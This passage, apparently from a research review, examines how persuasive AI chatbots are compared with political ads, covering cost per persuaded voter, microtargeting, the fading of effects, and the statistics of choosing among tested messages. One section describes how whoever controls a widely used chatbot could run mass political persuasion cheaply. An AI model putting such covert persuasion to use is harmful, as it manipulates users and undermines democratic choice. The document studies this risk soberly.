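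The newest comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), tested AI against skilled human persuaders. Among participants whom the researchers later managed to question again, the immediate effect was 12.9 points for AI and 7.3 for humans. Evidence up to early 2025 suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive, but since then it has favoured AI in conversation. Comparisons across separate studies are less reliable. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, puts the effect of Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris chatbot on likely Trump voters at 3.9 points, about four times that of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. Those ads were tested on different viewers and under different survey conditions, which is why Chen, Kalla and Le wanted to test the ads and the chatbots in one experiment.

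### Tailored against untailored messages

Neither result shows that AI persuades by knowing its audience. According to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, microtargeting works only if different groups respond differently to the same message. If an argument that is strong for one group is strong for all, the sender can use the best argument for everyone.

Argyle and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 the personal details and political views of some participants but not others. The generic and tailored messages were about equally persuasive, and six turns of direct argument did no better than a single message. Their experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points but could have missed a real advantage of 1 point. An extra point would be valuable to a campaign whose average message moves people by 3 points in a survey.

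Lin and colleagues reached a similar result in Poland, with less precision. Removing personalisation from the chatbot reduced its 9.9-point effect by 1.6 points, but the interval runs from a 6.0-point reduction to a 2.9-point increase. Forbidding the chatbot to use facts and evidence reduced the effect by 7.7 points in Poland and by 5.9 points, from 10.0, in Canada. Chen, Kalla and Le object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation generally, in which case the reduction would be weak evidence about the effect of facts themselves. Even so, nothing in these experiments suggests that most of the effect comes from personalisation.

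Detailed voter profiles in a simulated public are most useful to a campaign that wants a separate message for each kind of voter. If tailoring adds a point at most, a campaign would gain more from finding a message that works better on nearly everyone, and it can do that without simulating each voter closely.

### Why the effects shrink in ordinary life

All of these experiments start with a participant who has agreed to take part, is being paid, and has the message on the screen, a point most real messages never reach. Chen and colleagues made people watch the video and told them to pay careful attention. Lin and colleagues had participants write about their chosen issue before the conversation, so participants were already thinking about it and the model had their views as input.

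Outside a survey, a person first has to notice the message and then choose to engage with it. Chen and colleagues tested this with ads on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with their chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ads, 102 typed at least one statement and only 73 typed a second. If those 73 were as persuadable as the survey participants, among whom a 5-point effect remained after five weeks, the campaign would have gained between three and four supporters, an average effect of 0.04 points across everyone who saw the ads.

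Even that may be generous, because people who respond to such an ad are not a random sample. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that paid survey participants engaged more with the chatbot than people who came through Meta. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the manuscript that became Lin and colleagues' article, also worried that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments.

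Participants may also answer to please the researchers. After a polite conversation with a chatbot that plainly favours Harris, they can guess which way the researchers hope their answer will move, and moving a slider by three points takes almost no effort. A placebo group doesn't remove this problem, because its members haven't talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. It is also unclear how much participants in the Lin experiments knew. Nature Asia (2025) describes them as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, but the instructions given to American participants presented the conversation as a study of how humans and AI interact, and called the AI neutral.

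Another referee pointed out that a move from 100 to 98 on a preference scale changes no votes. Lin and colleagues can partly answer this, because they also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day, though this still measures stated intentions rather than actual votes. After the conversations, the share who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate was 2.1 points higher with the pro-Harris chatbot and 1.4 points higher with the pro-Trump one.

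Timing explains much of the shrinkage. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, people who returned more than a month later had kept about a third of their initial change in candidate preference. The figure would be a quarter if everyone who failed to return had lost the whole effect. But this calculation follows people whose answers had changed for whatever reason. When the researchers compared the two randomised groups directly, the remaining difference in preference was too small to distinguish from zero. Results for vote choice were inconsistent, with the effect on intending to vote for Harris almost unchanged at 3.0 points and no remaining effect on intending to vote for Trump.

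*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the longest follow-up, in which 2,782 people were questioned again after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A campaign that reached voters in the last week before an election would lose less of its effect, but those voters would already have heard most of the arguments.

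Finally, rival campaigns also try to persuade voters. In Canada, the chatbot supporting Mark Carney moved people 4.6 points towards him, and the one supporting Pierre Poilievre moved people 5.2 points the other way. If these effects simply add up, a voter who talked to both would end up less than a point from where they began.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues turned these steps into a price. They start from a distinction by the political scientist John Zaller, who divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most AI experiments measure only acceptance. The cost of one extra supporter depends on both:

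cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ lasting effect on that person

For advertising, they used the price of non-skippable YouTube ads, which is $50 per thousand showings, or five cents each. Their survey had found a lasting effect of about 5 points from the teacher's video. They assumed the real-world effect would be only 1 per cent of that, the same hundredfold reduction that Hewitt and colleagues applied to tested ads. That leaves 0.05 points, or 0.0005 as a fraction, and $0.05 divided by 0.0005 is $100.

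To recruit people to talk to the chatbot, they tried a plain Meta ad, a Meta ad offering $1, and the survey platform Prolific. They assumed that each conversation would have the full 5-point effect. The last column of the table repeats their calculation, assuming instead that ads and conversations both keep 14 per cent of their survey effect.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Cost per persuaded voter, as published | Cost if both keep 14% |
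|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, plain Meta ad | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad with $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

Chen and colleagues got the 14 per cent figure by asking 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of their video's survey effect would carry over to YouTube. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. The researchers chose a low figure because field effects are usually small and experts tend to be overconfident. That choice is defensible for ads, but nobody applied any reduction to the chatbot, and its apparent advantage depends on this difference. To match the ads' $100, a conversation must keep at least 48 per cent of its survey effect if the participant is recruited through Prolific, and 74 per cent if recruited through a plain Meta ad.

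Other inputs to the comparison also favour the chatbot. By Google's own figures, non-skippable ads cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings, which would lower the cost per persuaded voter to between $5 and $16. However, the 5-point effect came from a three-minute video, and ordinary campaign ads are much shorter. The $100 is also not comparable with the $200 a vote that Hewitt and colleagues assumed for television, because a "persuaded voter" here is someone who now supports cheaper tuition for undocumented immigrants, not someone who votes for a candidate.

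Cheaper models would barely reduce the cost of persuading a voter. Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, which comes to $1 of the $48 to $74 spent per persuaded voter. Nearly all the money goes to finding people willing to talk. A more persuasive model would reduce the cost more. If the lasting effect grew by half, roughly as the immediate effect on immigration views did between the 2025 and 2026 papers, the plain Meta ad would cost $49 per persuaded voter instead of $74.

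A better ad for the chatbot could save as much or more. If twice as many viewers responded to the plain Meta ad, the figure would fall to $37, assuming the extra people were as persuadable as the first ones. So a campaign with a good simulated audience might gain more from testing the ad that brings people to the chatbot than from testing the chatbot's arguments.

The chatbot's effect is also limited by how many people it can reach. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, and using the chatbot with all of them would yield 5,500 new supporters. Showing the Meta ad to 130 million adults would yield about 57,000, though Chen and colleagues think this estimate may be too high because people respond more readily to a university than to other senders. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and yield 21,000. In 2025 the researchers concluded that chatbots probably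 did not pose a substantial threat of mass persuasion, but that the risk would grow as more people used them.

### The case for real danger

Growing use of chatbots makes the case for danger serious. The cost calculation includes the cost of finding an audience, but the companies that run chatbots already have one. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users across six services in March 2025. Anyone who controls such a service, legitimately or not, pays almost nothing to reach people. The remaining cost is the five cents for running the model, which comes to $1 per persuaded person at a 5-point effect. Chen, Kalla and Le, who had all co-written the more reassuring paper, warned in 2026 that malicious actors who gained control of trusted AI systems could use them to run mass persuasion campaigns.

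An effect of 1.9 points remained after most of a year. This is small beside the original 12.9, but larger than most field estimates for campaign contact measured within weeks. If an operator drew one in ten of those 121 million users into a persuasive conversation and 1.9 points of the effect lasted, about 230,000 people would still hold the new view months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on behaviour, including whether people signed real petitions, so the effects cannot be explained entirely by people giving polite survey answers.

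Survey experiments could understate the risk. Velez and colleagues note that these experiments measure a single conversation, whereas a chatbot in daily use could return to a subject for weeks. Users may also come to trust a chatbot that has helped them with other things.

The best reply to this argument is the eight-week field experiment that Velez and colleagues then ran, because the persuader controlled a chatbot that people were already using, as the argument requires. The covert campaign had only about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. Hearing the persuasive message more often made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that repetition builds up a large effect. An operator who pushed harder might also lose users, since even this campaign made them less willing to come back.

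That experiment is not conclusive, because eight weeks is a short time to build trust. But the one-in-ten figure above assumes open, sustained political conversations, and the field experiment suggests that these seldom happen unless someone arranges them. Evidence of lasting changes in behaviour is even thinner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared an AI with professional charity canvassers and detected no effect of either on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

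The argument that AI persuasion is dangerous is mainly about who controls a widely used service. A campaign or influence operation that has well-tested messages but no such service still has to pay for its audience, at $2 to $4 per conversation by Chen and colleagues' figures.

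## Archives of tested advertisements: how much one message differs from another

A stronger message gives a sender more for the money it spends on reaching an audience, but testing can find one only if the candidate messages differ in their effects. Suppose every ad in a batch moves viewers by 0.8 points. A campaign gets 0.8 points whether it tests the ads or picks one at random, and picking at random saves the cost of the test. Now suppose half the ads move viewers by 0.4 points and half by 1.2. The average effect (μ) is still 0.8, but a campaign that can tell the two halves apart gains 0.4 points on average over a random pick. The spread of true effects (τ) is zero in the first batch and 0.4 in the second. This spread limits what any pretest can add, whether the respondents are people or language models.

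### A complete archive

To measure τ, researchers need a large collection of ads tested in the same way, including ones that failed. Campaigns seldom publish such tests, which may be because failures are embarrassing and successes could help their opponents. Academics often don't write up experiments that found no effect. The Swayable archive of 617 ads from 51 campaigns avoids this publication bias because Hewitt and colleagues received every test of a candidate video from the 2018 and 2020 elections.

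*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) shows how selective publication could mislead readers. The researchers tested 49 ads in 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. If journals had published only the statistically significant effects on candidates' favourability, readers would have seen one large positive result and three negative ones, and theorists could have attributed the pattern to the date or the sender. The full set shows a small positive average and no such pattern.

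The Swayable archive contains only videos for Democrats or against Republicans, and only ads that a campaign had already paid to produce. Ideas dropped at the script stage are missing, so raw drafts may differ more than these finished ads do, though twenty rewrites of one text by the same language model may differ less. Three of the article's eight authors work for Swayable, which sells the tests that the article recommends, and the lead author worked there for part of 2020. The data are public, however, and *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* recomputes the published figures from them without changing any conclusion.

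### Separating real differences from chance

Measured effects vary more than true effects, because every measurement includes some chance error. Two identical ads shown to different groups of 700 people will rarely get the same score. A random-effects meta-analysis works out how much variation chance alone would produce and attributes the rest to the ads:

variance of measured effects ≈ τ² + average squared standard error

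In an invented example, the measured effects have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and each has a standard error of 1.25. Subtracting the squared standard error from the variance of the measured effects (1.69 − 1.56) gives a τ² of 0.13, so τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, is about 0.36 points. A campaign that ignored the measurement error would think its ads' effects differed more than three times as much as they do.

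Ads in the same experiment also share a placebo group. If that group happens to contain too many Trump supporters, every anti-Trump ad in the experiment looks more effective than it is. Hewitt and colleagues' model accounts for this. The table below gives their results for vote choice in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals. The last column is τ divided by μ.

| Ads | Average effect (μ) | Spread of true effects (τ) | Spread within one experiment | τ/μ |
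|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 (1.60 to 2.94) | 1.42 (0.90 to 1.99) | 1.26 (0.75 to 1.82) | 0.63 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.18 (0.86 to 1.51) | 0.47 (0.00 to 0.85) | 0.37 (0.00 to 0.78) | 0.40 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 (0.69 to 1.00) | 0.34 (0.14 to 0.50) | 0.33 (0.10 to 0.48) | 0.40 |

Rounded, the average effects are 2.3, 1.2 and 0.8 points, and the spreads are 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The article's text gives the first spread as 1.5, which the errata correct to 1.4.

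Hewitt and colleagues put the average ratio of τ to μ at 0.51 and conclude that ads 51 per cent better or worse than average are common. If effects follow a bell curve, about one ad in six is at least that much better than average and one in six is at least that much worse. The 2018 ads raise the average ratio, which is about 0.40 in both sets from 2020. For a campaign choosing among its own drafts, the spread within one experiment is more relevant, because it excludes differences between races and between samples of respondents. For the 2020 races below the presidency, that spread is only 31 per cent of the average effect, and chance could account for it (p = 0.247). The evidence that presidential ads differ is stronger (p = 0.011 within experiments), though the differences are smaller in points.

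Hewitt and colleagues checked whether their method finds differences where none exist. In the *Online Appendix* (2024), they simulated 100 experiments with identical true effects and repeated this 500 times. The statistical test gave a false positive in 30 of the 500 runs, close to the expected 5 per cent. The estimate of τ was exactly zero in about half the runs, but in the others it was positive and sometimes approached 2 points. The simulated experiments were less precise than the real presidential tests. Even so, a positive estimate of τ is weak evidence of real differences unless its interval excludes zero.

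Hewitt and colleagues drew random subsets of 5 to 575 ads from their archive and recalculated the ratio for each. The ratio varied widely among the small subsets, so a consultant who has seen a few dozen tests can't know how much ads differ.

### What the better ads have in common

If the best ads shared some visible feature, a campaign could look for it and skip testing. Hewitt and colleagues collected theories about what makes ads persuasive from academic research and from Swayable's meetings with clients. Teams of students then coded every video for features such as tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts, production quality and how hard it pushed the viewer.

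Almost no feature of an ad predicted success consistently. Of 39 comparisons across elections, only one gave statistically significant results in the same direction every time. For example, ads with facts about the candidate improved favourability more in 2018 and in the 2020 races below the presidency, but not in the presidential race. Pushier ads improved favourability more in both 2020 sets, but they did not reliably win more votes. The coders also often disagreed about how pushy an ad was, with a reliability of only 0.22 for a single coder, where 1 is perfect agreement.

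Together, the main features explained between none and 39 per cent of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. The article gives the upper figure as 32 per cent, which the errata correct to 39. That is not trivial, but it measures how well a formula fits ads whose results are already known. A campaign needs a formula that works in the next election, but the features that mattered kept changing. A language model trained on decades of advice about campaign advertising could have the same problem, since much of that advice concerns these features.

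Prediction could still be possible even though simple rules fail. The ads may differ in ways that nobody coded, such as how well an argument rebuts last week's attack. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this kind of context is why rules don't carry over.

### A different reading of similar evidence

Coppock and colleagues reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that an ad's effect does not vary greatly from ad to ad or from person to person. They tested ads almost weekly from March to November 2016, usually assigning each of 1,000 people to watch one of two campaign ads, both ads, or a placebo ad for car insurance. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 points, which was not significantly different from zero. They could not rule out that all the ads were equally effective (p = 0.07). Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads from outside groups worked about as well as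 those from candidates.

Yet their estimate of τ for vote choice is 2 points, almost three times the average effect and about six times Hewitt and colleagues' figure for the 2020 presidential race. If that estimate were right and effects followed a bell curve, more than a third of the ads would have hurt the side that paid for them, and testing would be extremely valuable. Under the 2020 estimates, fewer than one presidential ad in a hundred would backfire. The 2020 figure deserves more weight because it comes from 292 ads with about 717 viewers each. In most weeks of the 2016 series, only about 250 people saw a given ad on its own, so each result had a margin of error of several points.

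*Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects a test of whether effects on vote choice differed by party and by whether respondents lived in a battleground state. The p-value was 0.0961, not 0.96 as the article reports. The corrected result is still not significant, but it no longer strongly supports the view that everyone responds alike.

Coppock is an author of both articles, which differ less on the facts than on what counts as small. A difference of 0.3 points between ads hardly matters to a scholar asking whether the right ad can transform an election, but it is a large fraction of the 0.8 points that a campaign about to spend $5 million on airtime expects to gain.

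### How well people predict the winner

Campaigns have long relied on experienced staff to choose their messages. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested how well practitioners judge persuasiveness. According to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, the study asked practitioners and members of the public which of 172 text messages gathered from political practice were more persuasive. Both groups did barely better than chance, and the practitioners did no better than the public.

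Expertise did help in a smaller test on a different subject. *Politicizing mask-wearing* (2022) asked 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople to forecast how seven messages about masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the results. But all three groups expected larger effects than the messages had. Because this test covered only seven messages, it is weaker evidence than the test with 172, and it doesn't show whether the experts could have picked the best message.

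Audience ratings can also fail to identify the most persuasive message. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors early in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023), participants rated many short messages, and several scored significantly higher than a standard public health message. The researchers then tested four messages in an experiment. All four made people more willing to follow health guidance than no message did, but none consistently beat the standard one across three studies. An appeal to reciprocity that had looked promising showed no significant advantage when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later. Either the first success was a fluke or the public's views had hardened in the meantime. Simulated audiences that only rate messages would have the same weakness.

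People are poor at forecasting how persuasive a message will be, so a simulator has a low baseline to beat. Their poor forecasts also suggest that the differences between messages are hard to detect, possibly for a simulator too.

### What testing is worth to a campaign

Hewitt and colleagues turned their estimates into votes by simulating a typical Senate campaign. Each run followed the same steps:

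1. Draw a true effect for each ad from a bell curve, with τ/μ set at 0.51.
2. Add the chance error that a test of a given size would produce.
3. Air the ad with the highest measured effect and spend the rest of the budget on it.
4. Count the votes from that ad's true effect, with an average ad gaining one vote per $200.

They ran this 10,000 times for each combination of number of ads and number of respondents, and looked for the combination that won the most votes. Each ad cost $15,000 to make, and each respondent cost $2.50. The best plan spent 10 to 13 per cent of the media budget on testing, including the extra ads. That share rose to between 13 and 17 per cent with a ratio of 1.01, and fell to zero with a ratio of 0.01.

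In one worked example, a campaign makes six ads instead of one and tests them on 20,000 people. This costs an extra $125,000 and gains about 1,500 votes, at $83 per vote, in an election with five million voters. The same money spent on ordinary airtime would have gained only 625 votes.

Testing helps rich campaigns more. It gains 1,581 votes for a campaign with a budget of $1 million and 15,197, nearly ten times as many, for one with $5 million. Total votes rise by 32 per cent in the smaller campaign and 61 per cent in the larger one, and the average cost of a vote falls from $200 to about $152 in the smaller and $124 in the larger. The large campaign can test more ads, and it also gains more votes from a better ad because it shows the ad more often. A cheap simulated test would remove part of this advantage, but a small campaign would still have less airtime for the winning ad.

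A campaign that is unsure how much its ads differ should lean towards testing them. If it wrongly believes that they hardly differ, it runs no tests and loses the whole gain from testing. If it overestimates the differences by a similar amount, it misspends only about 3 per cent of its budget, and the extra tests still improve its choice somewhat.

These results depend on the ratio of 0.51. At the 0.40 found in 2020, the best ad would stand out less and testing would gain fewer votes. The simulation also spends the whole airtime budget on one ad and assumes that viewers never tire of it. Real campaigns spread their money across more ads. Acronym ran 536 different ads in the trial of its 2020 digital campaign, and a campaign that needs many ads must run weaker ones as well as its best.

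### One viewing in a survey, one viewing on television

Hewitt and colleagues' conversion factor of about 100 compares the effect of watching an ad once in a survey with the effect of one exposure on television. They did not measure it by running the same ads in both places. They worked backwards from the price of a vote, in four steps:

1. Showing an ad to one person costs about 3 cents. If half of viewers vote, reaching one voter costs 6 cents.
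2. At $200 per net vote, 6 cents buys 0.0003 of a vote, or 0.03 points on the margin between the candidates.
3. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, so the candidate's own share rises by half as much, 0.015 points.
4. The average ad in the 2020 races below the presidency moved stated vote choice by 1.51 points in the survey, and 1.51 ÷ 0.015 is about 100.

The factor depends on the inputs. For presidential ads, Hewitt and colleagues get a factor of about 130 using a price of $365 per vote, and about 60 using a price of $170 from a different analysis of election results. A range of 60 to 130 is reasonable for a calculation this rough, which combines ads from different years and assumes a price for airtime.

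The factor of a hundred applies to a single television exposure, not to a whole advertising campaign. Campaigns show their ads many times, and if the effects added up, a hundred television exposures would move a voter as far as one viewing moves a survey respondent. The factor may not apply to letters, text messages or chatbot conversations, which reach people in other ways and at other prices.

### Whether differences shrink in proportion

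For choosing between ads, the exact factor matters less than whether it is the same for every ad. If it is, μ and τ both shrink a hundredfold and their ratio stays the same. In the 2020 races below the presidency, τ was 0.66 points on the measure used to derive the factor of 100, so it would be 0.0066 points on television. An ad one τ better than average would then persuade 66 more people per million viewings by voters.

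The ratio could also be higher or lower outside the survey. Suppose 0.4 of the 0.85 points in the presidential tests came from respondents who wanted to please the researchers, and that this raised every ad's result equally. The true average would be 0.45 points, but the differences between ads would be the same, so τ/μ would rise from 0.40 to 0.76 and testing would be worth relatively more. Suppose instead that half the variance between ads came from things that matter only in a survey. For example, a slow, detailed ad may do well with a paid respondent who has agreed to watch and badly with a viewer who is about to change the channel. The useful part of the ratio would then fall to about 0.28, and the campaign could not tell from a survey which part that was.

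Fading is another reason for doubt, and Hewitt and colleagues found little research on whether some messages fade faster than others.

The evidence in favour is mostly indirect. It includes the earlier work linking survey results to behaviour. Coppock and colleagues also showed seven of their ads in more than one week of the 2016 campaign and found no significant change in any ad's effect. Hewitt and colleagues analysed three sets of issue videos that researchers had tested twice, at least six months apart. The correlations below allow for chance error in both tests, and a value of 1 would mean that the true effects kept exactly the same relative positions.

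| Videos | Number tested twice | Correlation between the tests |
|---|---|---|
| For an immigration reform bill | 26 | 1.00 (−0.14 to 1.00) |
| Against a universal basic income | 10 | 0.20 (−1.00 to 0.76) |
| For progressive positions on various issues | 48 | 0.83 (0.12 to 1.00) |

Only the third interval excludes zero. In two of the three sets, and on average, the video that won the first test also beat the average video in the second. This is encouraging for a campaign that tests in spring and advertises in autumn. The results show that an ad's advantage can last, but because both tests were surveys, they don't show that it carries over to television.

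Proportional scaling is therefore a reasonable assumption, but no one has tested it directly. If survey and field rankings agree only partly, a campaign will get only part of its measured survey advantage in the field. A simulator trained to predict survey results would have the same weakness in addition to its own errors.

### Choosing a different message for each group

A campaign can also use its test results to choose the best message for each kind of voter. MIT News describes an experiment on this by Tappin, Wittenberg, Hewitt and colleagues, *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). The researchers used earlier tests to predict which video would work best for whom. They then randomly assigned new respondents to see no video, a video picked at random, the video that had done best overall, or the one predicted to work best for them. Comparing the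 best overall video with the random one shows what ordinary testing adds, and comparing the targeted video with the best overall one shows what targeting adds to that.

Targeting helped in some conditions, but how much it helped differed greatly between the two policies in the main experiment, the immigration bill and the basic income. The advantage was smaller still in a second experiment, where the videos covered many issues. MIT Sloan reports that targeting by several traits at once, such as age, ideology and moral values, did no better than targeting by one.

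One likely reason is that each extra trait divides the test sample into smaller groups. If 700 people watch an ad and are split equally into Democrats, Republicans and independents, each group has about 230 viewers. Splitting each group equally into three age bands leaves fewer than 80 viewers per band. With so few people, chance error can easily exceed the real differences in how groups respond, which seem to be modest. Hewitt and colleagues found similar average effects for men and women, and somewhat larger effects for independents than for partisans.

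In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), GPT-4 wrote messages tailored to people's political and demographic details. These messages were persuasive, but on average no more so than the best message written without those details. Simulated respondents can make up for the shortage of data on small groups, but they don't make tailoring more useful where real groups respond in much the same way.

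## The arithmetic of choosing the best of several messages

A campaign that sends its top-scoring message gains most when its messages differ widely, the scores rank them accurately and there are many to choose from. One formula combines the three:

gain = ρ × τ × m(K)

The gain is the average extra persuasive effect, in percentage points, compared with picking a message at random from the same batch. K is the number of messages in the batch, and τ is the spread of their true effects, which was between 0.3 and 1.4 points in the Swayable archive. The ranking accuracy, ρ, is the correlation between the scores and the true effects, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for uninformative scores. The last term, m(K), is the average of the largest of K random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean.

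The calculations below are illustrations that use estimated or assumed values in the formula. Nobody has measured the resulting gains in a real campaign.

### Where the formula comes from

Suppose first that the scores are perfect, so the campaign always finds the best message. If true effects follow a bell curve, the best of K messages lies m(K) standard deviations above the average. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral that defines this number:

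m(K) = K ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. A draw of size x is the largest only if the other K − 1 draws all fall below it, which happens with probability Φ(x)^(K−1). The formula multiplies by K because any of the K draws could be the largest. It gives 0.56 for two messages, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

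Real scores are imperfect, so the message with the highest score may not be the best one. The winner's score still lies m(K) standard deviations above the average score. But a message that scores one standard deviation above average has a true effect only ρ standard deviations above average, because part of its high score is error. The winner's expected advantage is therefore ρ × m(K) standard deviations of true effect, or ρ × τ × m(K) points.

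This reasoning assumes that scores and true effects both follow bell curves and are linearly related. It also assumes that the messages are drawn independently from one pool, that the pool exists before anyone scores it, and that the scorer is equally accurate across the pool.

Advertising researchers have long used models of this kind. Krieger, Lodish and Hu (2016), in *An Integrated Procedure to Pretest and Select Advertising Campaigns for TV*, asked nine senior marketing executives how much a brand gains from testing. They treated the answer as the advantage of the better of two campaigns and worked backwards to the spread by dividing it by 0.564. For a brand with sales of $500 million, the executives' best guess was a gain of about $27 million in profit, which implies a standard deviation of about $49 million between campaigns. Nine people's guesses are weak evidence about the spread,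 as Krieger and colleagues acknowledge.

Message effects may also not follow a bell curve. *The Value of Competition Among Agencies in Developing Ad Campaigns* (O'Connor et al., 1996) revisited an early-1970s model that assumed a bell curve, and found that the effects of real consumer ads were quite skewed. In the paper's simulations, this skew strengthened the case for commissioning several competing ads. If political messages have a similar long tail of unusually good examples, the formula understates the gain from an accurate test.

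### Choosing among ten messages

Hewitt and colleagues found an average ratio of τ to μ of 0.51. At that ratio, choosing the top message from a perfect ranking of ten would beat the average by 0.51 × 1.54, or about 79 per cent. The advantage falls to 31 per cent with a ranking accuracy of 0.4, and to 16 per cent with 0.2. The table gives the figures for other batch sizes.

| Messages (K) | m(K) | Gain if ρ = 1 | Gain if ρ = 0.4 | Gain if ρ = 0.2 |
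|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% | 11% | 6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 59% | 24% | 12% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 79% | 31% | 16% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 128% | 51% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 196% | 79% | 39% |

The gain grows slowly with the number of messages. Going from ten messages to a hundred raises it by about 63 per cent, and going from a hundred to ten thousand raises it by only another 53 per cent. Very high values are rare in a bell curve, so each further increase takes many more messages. Doubling the accuracy, by contrast, doubles the gain. A simulator with an accuracy of 0.2 would have to screen more than 500 messages to match one with an accuracy of 0.4 that screens ten. With an accuracy of 0.4, screening ten thousand messages gives only the same gain as ranking ten perfectly.

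These percentages fall as the ratio falls. At the ratio of 0.40 that Hewitt and colleagues found in both sets of 2020 races, the 31 per cent becomes about 25 per cent. The percentages are also averages over many campaigns. With ten messages and an accuracy of 0.4, the message that tests best is worse than the average message in its pool about one time in four.

### Turning the gain into votes

At $200 per vote, $1 million of television advertising buys 5,000 votes. If the campaign can choose among ten ads with an accuracy of 0.4, and the extra ads cost nothing, it gains about 1,570 more votes, an increase of 31.4 per cent.

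However, nine extra videos at $15,000 each take $135,000 out of the airtime budget. The remaining $865,000 would win 4,325 votes with an average ad and about 5,680 with the chosen one. The net gain over making and airing just one video therefore falls to about 680 votes. With an accuracy of 0.2, it is about four votes.

A campaign that knew its simulator's accuracy was 0.4 would do best to make about six videos, for a net gain of about 820 votes. In Hewitt and colleagues' simulation of testing on people, a campaign of the same size gained 1,581 votes after paying its respondents. If that campaign also made six ads and spent the 10 to 13 per cent of its budget that they recommend on testing, its tests must have had an accuracy between 0.7 and 0.8. On those assumptions, a free simulator with about half the accuracy yields about half the votes.

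Written drafts cost almost nothing, so they are closer to the first case. But the price of $200 per vote comes from television, so only the percentage applies to letters or text messages.

### How accurate tests on people are

Tests on people also contain chance error. If n people see each message and their answers have a standard deviation of s, the accuracy of the test is:

ρ = τ / √(τ² + s²/n)

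The term s²/n is the variance that chance adds to each message's average. The placebo group does not appear in the formula, because an error in that group shifts all the messages' scores by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

Suppose that s, the variation left on the 0–100 scale after researchers adjust for party, ideology and similar traits, is 20 points. The 2020 presidential ads had a τ of 0.34 and about 717 viewers each, which gives an accuracy of about 0.41. The 2018 ads had only 479 viewers each, but they differed much more, with a τ of 1.42, so the accuracy is about 0.84.

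The second figure is probably too high. In 2018, Swayable asked respondents about their backgrounds only after showing them the video, so Hewitt and colleagues did not adjust for the answers. If s was 40 instead of 20, the accuracy in 2018 was about 0.61.

A campaign can improve accuracy by recruiting more people. To reach 0.8 for the presidential ads, it would need about 6,150 viewers per ad. At $2.50 per viewer, that costs about $15,400, slightly more than making the ad.

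A fair comparison is therefore between a simulator and the human test a campaign would actually run. A simulator with an accuracy of 0.4 would roughly match the typical presidential test of 2020 but do much worse than the tests of 2018. Human tests are least accurate when the messages differ least in persuasiveness, and in those cases even a perfect ranking would gain a campaign little.

The price of testing also matters, especially for small campaigns. Suppose a campaign has ten drafts that cost nothing to write, with a τ/μ ratio of 0.40. Showing each draft, and a placebo, to 717 people costs about $20,000. With a budget of $1 million, a free simulator needs an accuracy of about 0.37 to produce as many votes as the human test, whose accuracy is 0.41. With a budget of $100,000, the human test takes a fifth of the money, which cancels nearly all of its benefit, so almost any free simulator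 that beats chance would produce more votes. The small campaign could also run a smaller test, or none.

A campaign can combine a simulator with a human test. If each has an accuracy of 0.4 and their errors are unrelated, the average of their standardised scores has an accuracy of about 0.53. With ten messages and a ratio of 0.51, combining them raises the gain from 31 to about 41 per cent.

Noise in human tests also makes simulators look less accurate than they are. Researchers can't observe a message's true effect, so they usually judge a simulator by how well its scores correlate with the results of a human test. If the simulator's errors are unrelated to the test's, the observed correlation is the simulator's accuracy multiplied by the test's accuracy. Even a perfect simulator would show a correlation of only 0.41 with the 2020 presidential tests, and one with an accuracy of 0.4 would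 show about 0.17. A validation study therefore needs either very large human samples or a correction for this noise.

The calculations so far treat a message's effect in a survey as its true effect. Krieger and colleagues distinguish a pretest's reliability, roughly how consistent its results are, from its validity, how well those results predict what happens in the market. If survey and field effects had a correlation of 0.7, an illustrative figure, the test with an accuracy of 0.41 in the survey would have an accuracy of only 0.29 in the field.

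### Why the winning score is too high

The winning message's test score usually overstates how persuasive it is, because the message usually won partly on merit and partly by chance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest estimate tends to select one that is too high.

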